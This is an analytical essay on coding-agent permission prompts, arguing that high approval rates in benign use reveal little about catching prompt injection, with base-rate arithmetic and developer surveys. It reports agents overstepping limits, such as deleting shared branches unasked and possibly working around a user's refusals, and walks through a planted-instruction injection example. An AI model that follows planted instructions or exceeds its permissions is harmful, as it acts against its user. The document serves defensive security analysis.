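# Prompt injection and what approval rates from ordinary use can show about attacks

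## Permission prompts, prompt injection and the argument from high approval rates

A coding agent is a program that lets a language model do software work on a person's computer. The model reads files, edits them, runs commands, looks at the results and carries on until the task is complete. According to Soldani (2026) in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can reach the file system, the command line, a browser in which the user has already logged in, and outside services that it accesses under the user's identity. OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot are similar products.

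Much of the danger comes from the commands a coding agent runs. A command is a line of text that the operating system carries out with the user's rights, and it can run a test, install a library, delete a folder or send a file to a stranger's server. Coding agents have therefore usually shown a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve or refuse before the agent runs a command or takes another action. Users approve nearly all of these prompts, and Anthropic cited that fact in 2026 when it replaced most of the prompts in Claude Code with an automated check.

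How well the fact supports the decision depends partly on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content an agent reads, such as a file, a web page or a tool's output, to make the agent pursue the attacker's task instead of the user's. Most working days contain no such attack, so a figure based on those days may reveal little about what happens during one.

### Who or what decides whether a command runs

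Manual approval is the simplest arrangement. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Permission modes*, Claude Code in Manual mode stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. The user sees the proposed action and a short menu. In Copilot's command-line version, the menu includes options to refuse and tell the agent what to do instead, or to approve a tool for the rest of the session. Approval for the session covers more than it appears to. In an example from GitHub's *Configure Copilot CLI*, a user chooses this option when the agent wants to delete one named file. The agent may then run any deletion command until the session ends, including one that empties the whole folder.

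Answering permission prompts takes time. Visual Studio Magazine's *Hands On with VS Code 1.111 Autopilot Preview* (2026) describes a journalist's trial of an agent in Microsoft's editor VS Code in March 2026. The agent stopped for approval nine times in one early test and 13 times in another, for steps as routine as fetching data and counting words. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes with answering many permission prompts.

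One way to reduce the number of prompts is an allow rule, a setting that lets a class of commands run without a prompt. A rule can be narrow and cover a single test command, but a rule for anything that begins with "python" is very broad, since a Python program can do nearly everything its user can. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) treats such broad rules as practically equivalent to allowing every command.

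Auto mode is the Claude Code setting in which a second model, a classifier, decides instead of the user whether an action may run. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually tries another approach, and the user sees a prompt again only in certain cases, such as after three blocks in a row. Codex has a similar setting called Auto-review. According to GitHub (2026), Copilot's version, assisted permissions, uses a model to approve clearly safe requests and leaves all the others to the user.

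In bypass mode, the agent acts with no permission prompts and no automated reviewer. Anthropic included the word "dangerously" in the name of the option that turns it on. The equivalent is Full Access in Codex and Allow all in Copilot.

A sandbox, unlike all of these, is an isolated environment in which the system enforces limits on files and network access, regardless of how anyone judges a particular command. OpenAI's *Building Codex Windows sandbox* explains that in Codex the operating system starts each command with reduced permissions, which also apply to every process the command starts. By default, the agent can write only inside the project's folder and has no internet access. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* notes that even under Allow all, an enabled sandbox still restricts what terminal commands can access, although it does not cover every tool. The drawback is that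 the configuration must be changed whenever the agent needs access to something new.

### How planted text turns into a command

Suppose a user asks an agent to correct the spelling in an open-source project's documentation. One of the files, written by a stranger, contains a sentence that asks AI assistants to create an empty file named banana.txt in the user's home folder. The agent reads the file, treats the sentence as an instruction and proposes a command to create banana.txt. An empty file is harmless, but a real attacker would use the same method to ask for something worse.

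Under manual approval, a permission prompt appears after the agent proposes the command and before the computer runs it. The prompt shows a command that creates a file, but the sentence that led to it is in a document the user may never have opened. An attentive user might still wonder what banana.txt has to do with spelling, and refuse. If an allow rule covers creating files, the command runs without a prompt. In auto mode the classifier decides, and it should notice that the user never asked for such a file. In bypass mode the agent creates the file without asking. A sandbox that confines writing to the project's folder blocks the command, because the home folder is outside it. An agent such as Codex can then ask the user for permission to go outside the sandbox, and that request is also a permission prompt.

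Injection is only one of the ways in which an agent comes to propose something dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account from 25 March 2026, distinguishes four:

- Overeager behaviour: the agent understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would allow. A user asked Claude Code to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a project's code), and it set about deleting branches on the shared server.
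- An honest mistake: the agent misjudges how far an action reaches, for example by taking a shared resource for one that exists only for testing.
- Prompt injection.
- A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in March that it did not currently see this in practice.

Prompt injection is the only case in which an outside party chooses the action, and this affects what usage records can contain. Overeager behaviour and honest mistakes arise from ordinary work, so anyone who watches enough of it will collect examples. Anthropic keeps an internal log of them. The supply of injected commands depends on what attackers want, where they manage to plant their text and what they know about the defence. An adaptive attacker revises the attack after seeing how the defence responds and looks for whatever gets through, whereas mistakes are not designed to get past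 the defence.

### How the defaults changed in 2026

Anthropic introduced auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for customers on the Team plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* described it as a safer alternative to bypass mode but still advised people to use it in isolated environments. Manual approval remained the default. Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026) reports that auto mode became available on the Pro plan, which is for individual subscribers.

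Anthropic took the larger step on 7 August, when it announced that auto mode would become the default. The change took effect on 14 August for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had set a different default kept it. Enterprise customers and those who reach Claude through a cloud provider at first had to switch auto mode on themselves. According to a beginner's tutorial, *Claude code 新手篇 8.5* (timwei, 2026), an update on 25 September extended the default to every plan. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week, again for Pro, Max and Team.

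Current versions of Claude Code therefore start in auto mode on every plan and provider when someone opens a session in a terminal or VS Code. Some sessions still start in Manual mode, including those that run on a model too old for auto mode and those of organisations that use the configuration for American health-privacy law.

The other large products have not gone as far. In mid-2026, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* listed the Codex defaults as a sandbox limited to the project's folder, no network access, and approval requests sent to the user. Auto-review was optional. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI v0.147.0*, reports that an August release added a flag for handing approvals to the automatic reviewer, which suggests that users still had to turn it on. On 26 October, GitHub made assisted permissions generally available in Copilot, also as a setting that users select. An administrator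 can choose the default for a company's new sessions, but a session begins with manual approval if that default is unavailable or against policy. A smaller product, Posit Assistant, does start with a classifier. Posit's *Permissions & Trust* lists its Auto mode as the default.

### The argument for removing the prompts

Anthropic's case in August began from the approval rate, the share of permission prompts that users approve, whatever the prompts contain. The company had put it at 93% in March and now put it at 97%. Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

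1. Users approve almost every permission prompt.
2. People who approve almost everything are, for the most part, not reviewing what they approve.
3. A prompt that people do not review stops few dangerous actions.
4. Prompts are costly. They interrupt the work, and they push users towards broad allow rules and bypass mode, where nothing checks the command at all.
5. Something other than a prompt should therefore make the routine decisions.

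OpenAI's researchers rely most on the fourth premise. Under the heading "Approval friction harms security", *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes frustrated users who switch to Full Access, users who write overly permissive rules, and users who approve commands without fully understanding them, from fatigue or lack of expertise. This premise does not depend on the approval rate, because it would hold even if everyone who kept manual approval read each prompt carefully, as long as enough other people turned the prompts off.

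The first three premises do need the rate, and the step from the first to the second matters most. Anthropic took that step with some caution, writing that "most prompts are likely for safe, routine commands" and saying only that such a high rate "suggests" many users click through by reflex. It also based its decision on other evidence in the same announcement, including attack tests by its own staff and outside firms, a comparison of real sessions, and an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers were shown a dangerous command among ordinary ones. For high-stakes changes to production systems (the live systems that customers depend on), Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves, and in March it had called auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" in such places.

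A reader who rejects the approval rate as evidence has therefore not refuted Anthropic's whole case. But the rate is the first evidence about manual review in the announcement, and it is by far the easiest part of the case to repeat.

### The objection

Suppose two developers each answer a hundred permission prompts in a week, all for harmless commands. One reads and considers each command, while the other presses "yes" without looking. Both have an approval rate of 100%, and the record of their answers doesn't show which of them read the commands.

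Real usage records resemble that week. Benign telemetry, meaning records collected from ordinary sessions in which attacks are absent or very rare, consists almost entirely of prompts that a user is right to approve. The objection builds on this:

1. The approval rate is an average over all prompts, and in benign telemetry nearly all prompts are for harmless commands.
2. Careful and careless users both approve harmless commands, so both produce a high rate.
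3. An injected command is not a random draw from the ordinary ones. An outsider picked it, perhaps because it resembles what users approve all day.
4. The worth of a prompt as a defence against injection depends on how users answer the few prompts that an attack produces.
5. A high approval rate in ordinary use therefore does not show that prompts are worthless against attacks.

OpenAI's researchers accept something close to the first premise when they test Auto-review, their own replacement for permission prompts. Trębacz and colleagues measured how often it gets in the way on real internal traffic, but they tested its safety on synthetic cases because ordinary traffic "undersamples the long tail of possibly dangerous scenarios". Their point about an automated reviewer applies equally to a human one, who sees the same traffic.

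The third premise helps defenders of the prompts less than it may seem to. If attackers can choose commands that look routine, users may do worse at catching attacks than at catching an agent's own mistakes, which aren't designed to look routine. The objection removes a reason to think that people miss injected commands, but it doesn't show that people catch them.

People who object that the approval rate is no evidence about attacks can easily go on to claim that the prompts should stay. That second claim is about what a company should ship, and it needs a good deal more support. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second. If experiments show that people approve dangerous commands and that a classifier stops most of them, the case for replacing the prompts doesn't depend on the approval rate. Someone might also grant that a 97% approval rate is a sign of inattention and still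 want to keep the prompts, because even a distracted user stops an attack now and then, and a company can add a sandbox or a classifier without taking the user's veto away.

Settling the second claim would require comparing human and automated reviewers on the same dangerous actions. The basic measure is the catch rate, the share of dangerous actions that a reviewer stops. The miss rate is the share that the reviewer lets through. The false alarm rate, the share of harmless actions that a reviewer blocks, also matters because a reviewer who blocks everything has a perfect catch rate but is useless. Tests of injection often also report the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that make the agent do what the attacker wanted. This rate depends on the model's own resistance as well as on any reviewer, and a result against a fixed set of attacks may not hold against an attacker who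 adapts. Prevalence, the share of prompts or actions that are in fact dangerous, determines how much one can learn from an approval rate.

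## The arithmetic of approval rates when attacks are rare

An approval rate combines users' answers to harmless prompts with their answers to prompts that an attack has produced. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose for now that every prompt is one or the other. Let p be the prevalence of attacks among the prompts. Users approve a share b of the harmless prompts and a share m of the attack prompts, so m is their miss rate. The overall approval rate, r, is then:

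r = (1 − p)b + pm

A company can read r from its usage records, but not m, because the records don't mark which prompts came from attacks.

### A worked example

Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 comes from an attack and that users approve 97% of the harmless ones. Here are the answers of two imaginary reviewers to a million prompts, 100 of which are attacks:

| | Stops every attack | Stops no attack |
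|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts approved | 969,903 | 969,903 |
| Harmless prompts refused | 29,997 | 29,997 |
| Attack prompts approved | 0 | 100 |
| Attack prompts refused | 100 | 0 |
| Approval rate | 96.99% | 97.00% |

The reviewer that stops every attack and the reviewer that stops none have approval rates that differ by only 0.01 percentage points, or 100 refusals in a million prompts.

Chance alone produces bigger differences than that. If each answer independently has a 3% chance of being a refusal, the number of refusals in a million prompts has a standard deviation (a measure of chance variation) of √(1,000,000 × 0.97 × 0.03), or about 171. The true variation is probably larger because real answers are clustered, with one person answering many prompts about one project.

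The prevalence of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption, but there is a measurement for one channel, web pages. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from a public archive for known injection phrases and checked the matches. They found planted instructions on 9,676 pages, about one in 124,000. Many of the instructions were nuisances, such as a request for random numbers. The share of permission prompts that are attacks may differ from this figure, because an agent may read dozens of pages in a session or none, usually ignores planted instructions, and also meets them in repositories and tool outputs, which the search didn't cover. But if the true prevalence is far below 1 in 10,000, the approval rate is even less informative. With one attack in a million prompts, the perfect reviewer would refuse only one more prompt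 than the useless one.

More records would reduce the effect of chance. In 100 million prompts, the perfect reviewer makes 10,000 extra refusals, while the standard deviation is only about 1,700. But to attribute those extra refusals to caught attacks, an analyst would have to know b to within a hundredth of a percentage point, and b can change by much more than that when the users, the tasks or the model change. Anthropic's published approval rate rose by four percentage points between March and August, which means 40,000 fewer refusals per million prompts, 400 times the effect of catching every attack in the example.

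When b is unknown, a 97% approval rate limits the possible catch rate only if attacks make up more than 3% of prompts. Users refuse three prompts in every 100, so if attacks make up 3% or less, users could have refused all of them or none, and the catch rate could be anything from zero to 100%. If attacks made up 6% of prompts, users must have approved at least half of them, but attacks are presumably far rarer than that in ordinary work.

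### From a high rate to clicking by reflex

Anthropic treats the high approval rate as a symptom of inattention rather than using it to calculate m. This is a more reasonable use of the number, but the argument needs one more fact.

In a simple model, some users approve everything by reflex, and the rest read each prompt and refuse a few harmless ones because they would rather do the job another way. Both groups see the same number of prompts, and only the readers refuse any. If the overall approval rate is 97% and readers refuse 3% of their prompts, every user is a reader. If readers refuse 6%, half of the users approve by reflex, and if they refuse 30%, nine in ten do. The approval rate therefore can't show how many users read the prompts unless we also know how often an attentive person would refuse an ordinary command.

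Anthropic offers a comparison that might supply the rate at which attentive users refuse commands. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of permission prompts. If attentive users refused commands as often as users reject plans, the same calculation would put the share of users who approve reflexively at 92%. But there's little reason to expect equal rates, because users can easily disagree with a plan about what to do, but once they've accepted it, they have little reason to refuse a command to run the tests. The comparison makes it hard to argue that Claude Code users simply agree to whatever it proposes, but it is at best suggestive evidence that they don't read the commands.

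### The base-rate fallacy

The same difficulty has long been known in computer security as the base-rate fallacy, which is judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rarely the thing it detects occurs. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, introduces it with a medical example. A disease affects one person in 10,000, and a test for it is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. In a million people, 100 are sick, and 99 of them test positive. Of the 999,900 healthy people, 9,999 also test positive. A person who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being sick.

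Axelsson then applied this to software that watches computers for break-ins. He assumed a small site that produces a million log records a day, of which 20 come from intrusions. Even if the software detected every intrusion and raised a false alarm on only one in 100,000 harmless records, about a third of its alarms would be false. If it raised a false alarm on one in 1,000, about 98% would be false, and Axelsson expected that people would no longer care when an alarm went off.

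A refused permission prompt means the reviewer judged that something was wrong. In the worked example, the perfect reviewer refuses 30,097 prompts, of which 100, or about 0.3%, are attacks. The rest are harmless commands that the user didn't want. An auditor who picked 100 of these refusals at random would have about a 72% chance of finding no attacks, and might easily conclude that the prompts weren't catching any.

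The approvals mislead in the opposite direction. When intrusions are very rare, the absence of an alarm nearly always means that nothing is wrong, however poor the detector is. Axelsson calls this a "base-rate fallacy in reverse". The reviewer in the table who stops no attacks could truthfully report that 99.99% of the commands they approved were harmless.

The same arithmetic applies to automated reviewers. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes models that look for malicious commands. They produced far more false alarms than its authors expected, which they eventually traced to the base rate. For detectors of prompt injection, *PromptShield* (2025) argues that a low false alarm rate should take priority because most inputs are benign. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) accordingly compares detectors at a false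 alarm rate of 1%. Even that rate is high if attacks are as rare as in the example, because a million tool outputs would produce about 10,000 false alarms and at most 100 correct ones.

### Why past use does not sample future attacks

So far p and m have been fixed numbers that the records are too coarse to reveal. With an attacker involved, they aren't fixed.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering with innocent messages that come from a stable source and a spammer who sees the filter. The spammer alters each message until it gets through, as long as the alteration costs less than the spammer stands to gain. The filter's behaviour therefore determines what the next batch of spam looks like. Dalvi and colleagues note that methods designed for data that drift over time don't solve this, because they don't allow the drift to depend on the classifier.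 Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer*, describe the general problem as working with a machine whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment", whereas random faults are not timed to do harm.

An attacker who has to get past a permission prompt can choose the command, its disguise and its timing. Some prompts make disguise easier because they give the user too little information to judge the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found this problem in 31 of the 290 reports it analysed about agents and files. For example, a request to run a setup script can look routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

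The timing of an attack matters because reviewers' attention varies. Axelsson repeats old security lore, citing a 1948 source, that an intruder should tackle an alarm system during the site's normal operation, when the staff are used to false alarms. The modern counterpart would be a malicious request that arrives after dozens of harmless ones. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind anticipate attacks designed to tire out human reviewers or show them a harmless-looking summary.

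Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated the effect of reviewer fatigue. In one version, the reviewer judges the first 25 requests perfectly and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a floor of 20%. Turan ran 125 agent actions past this reviewer, two-thirds of which deserved a human check. 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the system referred every action to the reviewer, compared with 42% when it referred only 64% of actions, even though some dangerous actions then ran unchecked. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in real people, so the percentages mean little in themselves. But if attention declines in anything like this way, the miss rate m depends on how many prompts the product shows, and a rate measured under one design won't carry over to another.

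Removing the prompts is a much larger design change. Attackers who no longer have to get past a person can make commands look acceptable to a classifier instead of routine to people. The number of attempts may also change. In an April 2026 survey of public web pages, Google reported a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. It expects further growth because attackers weigh costs against benefits and agents are becoming more valuable targets. If permission prompts have discouraged some attackers, today's low prevalence is partly due to the prompts and could rise once they are gone. If the classifier is harder to fool than a tired user, prevalence could fall instead. A company can't tell which will happen from records collected while the prompts were in use, however many it has. For the same reason, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues that a defence should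 be tested against the strongest attacker who knows how it works, rather than a fixed collection of old attacks.

### When a prompt is worth its cost

A reviewer who misses most attacks might still be worth having if attacks do enough harm. It is simple to calculate how much harm is enough, but every input to the calculation is an assumption.

Suppose a user answers 10,000 prompts and spends five seconds on each, which takes 13.9 hours in total. Suppose also that one of the prompts is an attack and that users catch one attack in seven, roughly the rate at which paid testers caught a dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment. Users then spend an average of about 97 hours, or two and a half working weeks, for each attack they stop. If the only drawback of the prompts is the time they take, they are worthwhile only if a successful attack does more damage than 97 hours of work is worth.

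In general, the break-even cost of an attack is t/(pc), where t is the time per prompt and c is the catch rate, equal to 1 − m. The result is very sensitive to the inputs. In this table, everything not mentioned in a row stays as in the first:

| Assumptions | Break-even cost of one attack |
|---|---|
| 1 attack in 10,000 prompts, 5 seconds per prompt, 1 in 7 caught | 97 hours |
| 1 attack in 1,000 prompts | 9.7 hours |
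| 1 attack in 1,000,000 prompts | about 9,700 hours |
| 2 seconds per prompt | 39 hours |
| 15 seconds per prompt | 292 hours |
| 1 in 2 caught | 28 hours |
| 1 in 20 caught | 278 hours |
| 30 seconds per prompt, 9 in 10 caught | 93 hours |

The prevalence of attacks matters most because it is the input people know least about. As it drops from one in a thousand prompts to one in a million, the break-even point rises from just over a day's work to nearly five years' work.

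In the last row, someone who takes 30 seconds over each prompt and catches nine attacks in ten breaks even at almost the same point as someone in the first row, who takes five seconds and catches one in seven. Above that point the careful reviewer does much better. If an attack wastes 1,000 hours of work, careful answers bring an average net gain of about 817 hours per 10,000 prompts, and quick ones about 129. So a low catch rate among hurried users could be a reason either to remove prompts or to show fewer and get people to read them. The comparison doesn't show whether people would read them.

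The calculation leaves out the agent's own mistakes, some of which permission prompts also stop. That benefit may well be larger than the benefit of stopping attacks. The calculation also counts only the seconds spent answering a prompt, not the time the agent sits idle until the user notices it or the time the user takes to return to what they were doing. Finally, it ignores other defences. If a classifier or sandbox already stops nine attacks in ten, and the user catches the rest at the same rate as before, the prompts would prevent a tenth as many attacks, and the break-even loss from an attack would rise from 97 hours to about 970.

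An average can also be a poor guide when losses are very uneven. One successful attack might expose a password that takes an hour to replace, while another might destroy a company's customer records, and much of that loss would fall on people who never saw the approval prompt. A developer could therefore rationally approve requests without reading them, even when their employer or its customers would want them to read each one.

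Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that users are rational to ignore security advice, because the advice saves them from the direct cost of attacks but imposes "far greater indirect costs in the form of effort". One of his examples, quoted in *Users Rationally Rejecting Security Advice* (Schneier on Security, 2009), is the browser warning about a faulty website certificate. Every such warning appeared to be a false alarm, which resembles a developer's experience of permission prompts. However, Herley's argument is about whether the effort is worthwhile, and it would hold even for users who were very good at spotting attacks.

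### What the approval rate can support

The approval rate is no better as evidence for approval prompts than as evidence against them. If a 97% rate is compatible both with users who miss every attack and with users who catch every attack, then the 3% of refusals are not evidence that the prompts work. The small number of harm reports does not show this either, because when attacks are this rare, there would be little harm to report whatever safeguards were in place.

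Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that no observation can refute a claim that a precaution is necessary, because observation can reveal that a system is insecure but can't establish that it is secure. If a company removed its prompts and saw no attack for a year, a defender of the prompts could still attribute that to luck. A defender who wants to keep a safeguard until someone proves it useless is therefore asking for proof that observation can't provide. People who want to keep the prompts and people who want to remove them both need evidence about whether reviewers catch attacks.

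Such evidence has to come from prompts whose correct answer the investigator knows in advance. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors in an agent's output and checking whether the user catches them. This avoids the problem of prevalence, because the investigator decides how many dangerous items to include and can calculate the miss rate from those alone. The investigator would learn more about m from a hundred planted prompts than from a hundred million ordinary ones, but would still have to choose commands like those a real attacker would use.

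The approval rate measures the share of prompts that interrupted the work without changing it. At a 97% approval rate and five seconds per prompt, approvals account for about 13.5 of the 13.9 hours in the example. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes users who turned the prompts off rather than answer hundreds per session; 300 prompts at five seconds each would take 25 minutes. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, participants said that they clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when short of time. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, rather than growing trust in the agent.

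A vendor can use approval rates to find the approval prompts that waste the most time. If users approve one type of command 99.9% of the time, asking about it changes what the agent does once in a thousand prompts. Dropping that prompt saves users many clicks and seems to do little harm, but it also gives attackers a reason to use that type of command.

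## Usage records and surveys of how developers answer ordinary prompts

Anthropic published its two approval rates for Claude Code in March and August 2026. It did not say how many users or prompts they were based on, what period they covered, or whether people who answered more prompts counted for more. The August announcement includes other figures from Claude Code's records, several of which describe what users do to avoid prompts.

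| What Anthropic counted | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approved | March 2026 | 93% |
| Permission prompts that users approved | August 2026 | 97% |
| Plans that users rejected | August 2026 | 39% |
| Active command-line users who had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand | June 2026 | 49.5% |
| Users who had used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands | June 2026 | 62% |
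| Interactive sessions that started in bypass mode | June 2026 | 25% |

The share of users with a handwritten rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules are very broad. Anthropic writes that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% cover an interpreter, a program such as Python that runs whatever code it receives. The wording doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active command-line users or only of those who wrote rules. In the first case, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one; in the second, about half did.

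### Which commands produce a prompt at all

An approval rate covers only the commands that reach a person, and users have a lot of control over which ones do. Suppose a developer gets 100 prompts in a week. Ninety are for running tests, and the developer approves all of them. The other ten are for various commands, and the developer refuses three. The approval rate is 97%. The developer then writes an allow rule for the tests and does the same work the following week. With only the other ten prompts left and three refused again, the approval rate is 70%, although the developer judges commands as before.

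People tend to write allow rules for the commands they always approve, so wider use of these rules should lower the approval rate. Bypass mode should also lower it if most people who choose that mode would have approved everything anyway. Yet the published rate went up. Claude may have become better at proposing commands that users want, new users may behave differently from old ones, people may be approving prompts with less thought, or Anthropic may have changed how it measures the rate. The published figures don't show which of these explanations are correct.

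For attacks, the missing prompts matter more than changes in the average approval rate. When an allow rule covers an injected command, the command runs without a prompt, so the approval rate doesn't change. The same is true in the quarter of interactive sessions that start in bypass mode, unless the user switches to another mode. When a user picks "don't ask again", the records show one approval, but any number of similar commands can then run uncounted. So knowing m, the share of attack prompts that users approve, isn't enough to work out how many injected commands run.

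While auto mode is on, Claude Code ignores allow rules broad enough to let arbitrary code run, so the classifier checks commands that many users in Manual mode had exempted from review. This counts in Anthropic's favour, because auto mode can make those users safer without being as strong as manual approval of every command. It only has to improve on manual approval as they actually use it. But this argument depends on the settings figures, not on the approval rate.

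### Why people reject plans

Developers' accounts of correcting agents suggest that much of the gap between rejected plans and refused prompts has little to do with danger. Anthropic takes the gap as a sign that people look more closely at plans, which may well be true.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Most of them used Claude Code, often alongside other agents. When asked why they step in while an agent is working, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, 54% said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% said it had changed more than they requested. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

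Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used Claude to sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions in Claude Code by their apparent reason. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). The next most common reason was that Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Stopping a dangerous action is not among the five common reasons that Anthropic lists.

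Disagreements of this kind first come up in a plan, but rejecting a plan is also a normal way to revise it. Someone who sends a plan back twice and accepts the third version has rejected two of the three plans, even if none of them contained anything dangerous. Anthropic has not published how many of the rejections were about safety.

### How habits change with experience

The February study also shows how supervision differs between new and experienced users. It covers people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. At around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among users with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced ones. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or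 the user interrupts it.)

Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and 57% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said that they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. Anthropic also mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. The most experienced users in the study are also unusual, because reaching 750 sessions between late September and the middle of February takes about five sessions a day, weekends included. Some of the rise in automatic approval may reflect who uses Claude Code that heavily, rather than a change in any one person's behavior.

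Watching an agent works much better against mistakes that a user can catch early than against attacks that finish quickly. A user who notices within a minute that an agent is rewriting the wrong part of a program loses little time. But an injected command that sends a password to a stranger can finish before anyone has read it, and interrupting the agent afterwards doesn't undo the disclosure. The rising interruption rate is therefore decent evidence that experienced users haven't stopped supervising, but little evidence that they would stop an attack in time.

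The best evidence that follows the same people over time comes from a different kind of approval, the review of pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which a reviewer can approve, comment on or send back. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests written by coding agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier halves of the reviewers' histories to 36.8% in the later halves. When they divided each history into tenths, the rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last, while the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

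Yu and colleagues checked several innocent explanations for this trend. The typical pull request didn't get smaller. A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did. Reviewers also weren't becoming more lenient in general, since approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June. However, this compares groups of reviews and doesn't follow individuals.

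Yu and colleagues couldn't rule out the most important alternative explanation, which is that the agents' code got better. All the main agents received updates during the period, and the people directing them may also have learned which tasks to assign. Better code would lead to more approvals and fewer comments even if reviewers paid as much attention as before. Yu and colleagues think habituation fits the data best because reviewers who became more approving also cut back most on comments, but better code could produce that pattern too.

 

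Reviewers approved agents' pull requests about a third of the time, though many of the other reviews were comments rather than refusals. Like the rejected plans, this suggests that how often developers agree with an agent depends heavily on what they are judging.

### What developers say they read

Usage records show how developers answered prompts but not how carefully they read them, so researchers have asked developers directly. Wu and colleagues listed seven types of agent action and asked how often people approve each without close review. Of the 203 respondents, 64% said they often did so for at least one type. The share was similar among developers who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes (61%, or 64 of 105) and among the others (67%, or 65 of 97), and chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

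"At least one type out of seven" is a low threshold, however. For each type, most respondents said they do not often approve without close review. The share who said they often do ranged from 21%, for reading passwords and other sensitive files, to 36%, for using the internet, outside services or connected tools. It is unfortunate that this last type gets the least scrutiny, because attackers can use the internet and connected tools to send in planted instructions and take out stolen data.

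Developers who were aware of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to say they often approved some type of action without close review (70%, against 43% of those who weren't aware of any). The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Heavy use might otherwise have explained it, since heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions. The unaware group had only 46 people, and a survey taken at one moment can't show whether the awareness or the approval habit came first. Still, the result doesn't support the hope that publicity about attacks alone will make people read their prompts.

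*Let the Agent Do It?* reports somewhat more attentive habits. Its researchers interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

An average approval rate also doesn't show how attention varies between prompts. In the survey, 77% of respondents said that they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. If they do, people could approve 97% of prompts and still be fairly good at catching a command that looks dangerous or out of place, but they would be much worse at catching one that an attacker had made to look familiar.

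Both surveys sampled volunteers and relied on self-report. People misremember, and few like to describe themselves as careless. Wu and colleagues didn't ask about allow rules, so some respondents may have described only the prompts that their rules didn't already approve.

The interviews in *Let the Agent Do It?* also raise a doubt about the refusals in usage records. After one practitioner refused several requests from Codex, it stopped asking and carried on with the task. The practitioner couldn't tell whether Codex had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusal. Agents are supposed to look for another route when a user says no, so a recorded refusal shows only that one command didn't run. The outcome the user wanted to prevent may have happened anyway.

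### Harm in flagged sessions

One of Anthropic's studies measured harm instead of approval clicks. From May to June 2026, Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only accounts that had opted in to data use for training and analysis. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured the severity of harm, with 0 for a reversible action in the user's own workspace, 7 for something like deleting rows from a production database, and 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

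Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every severity level Anthropic tested.

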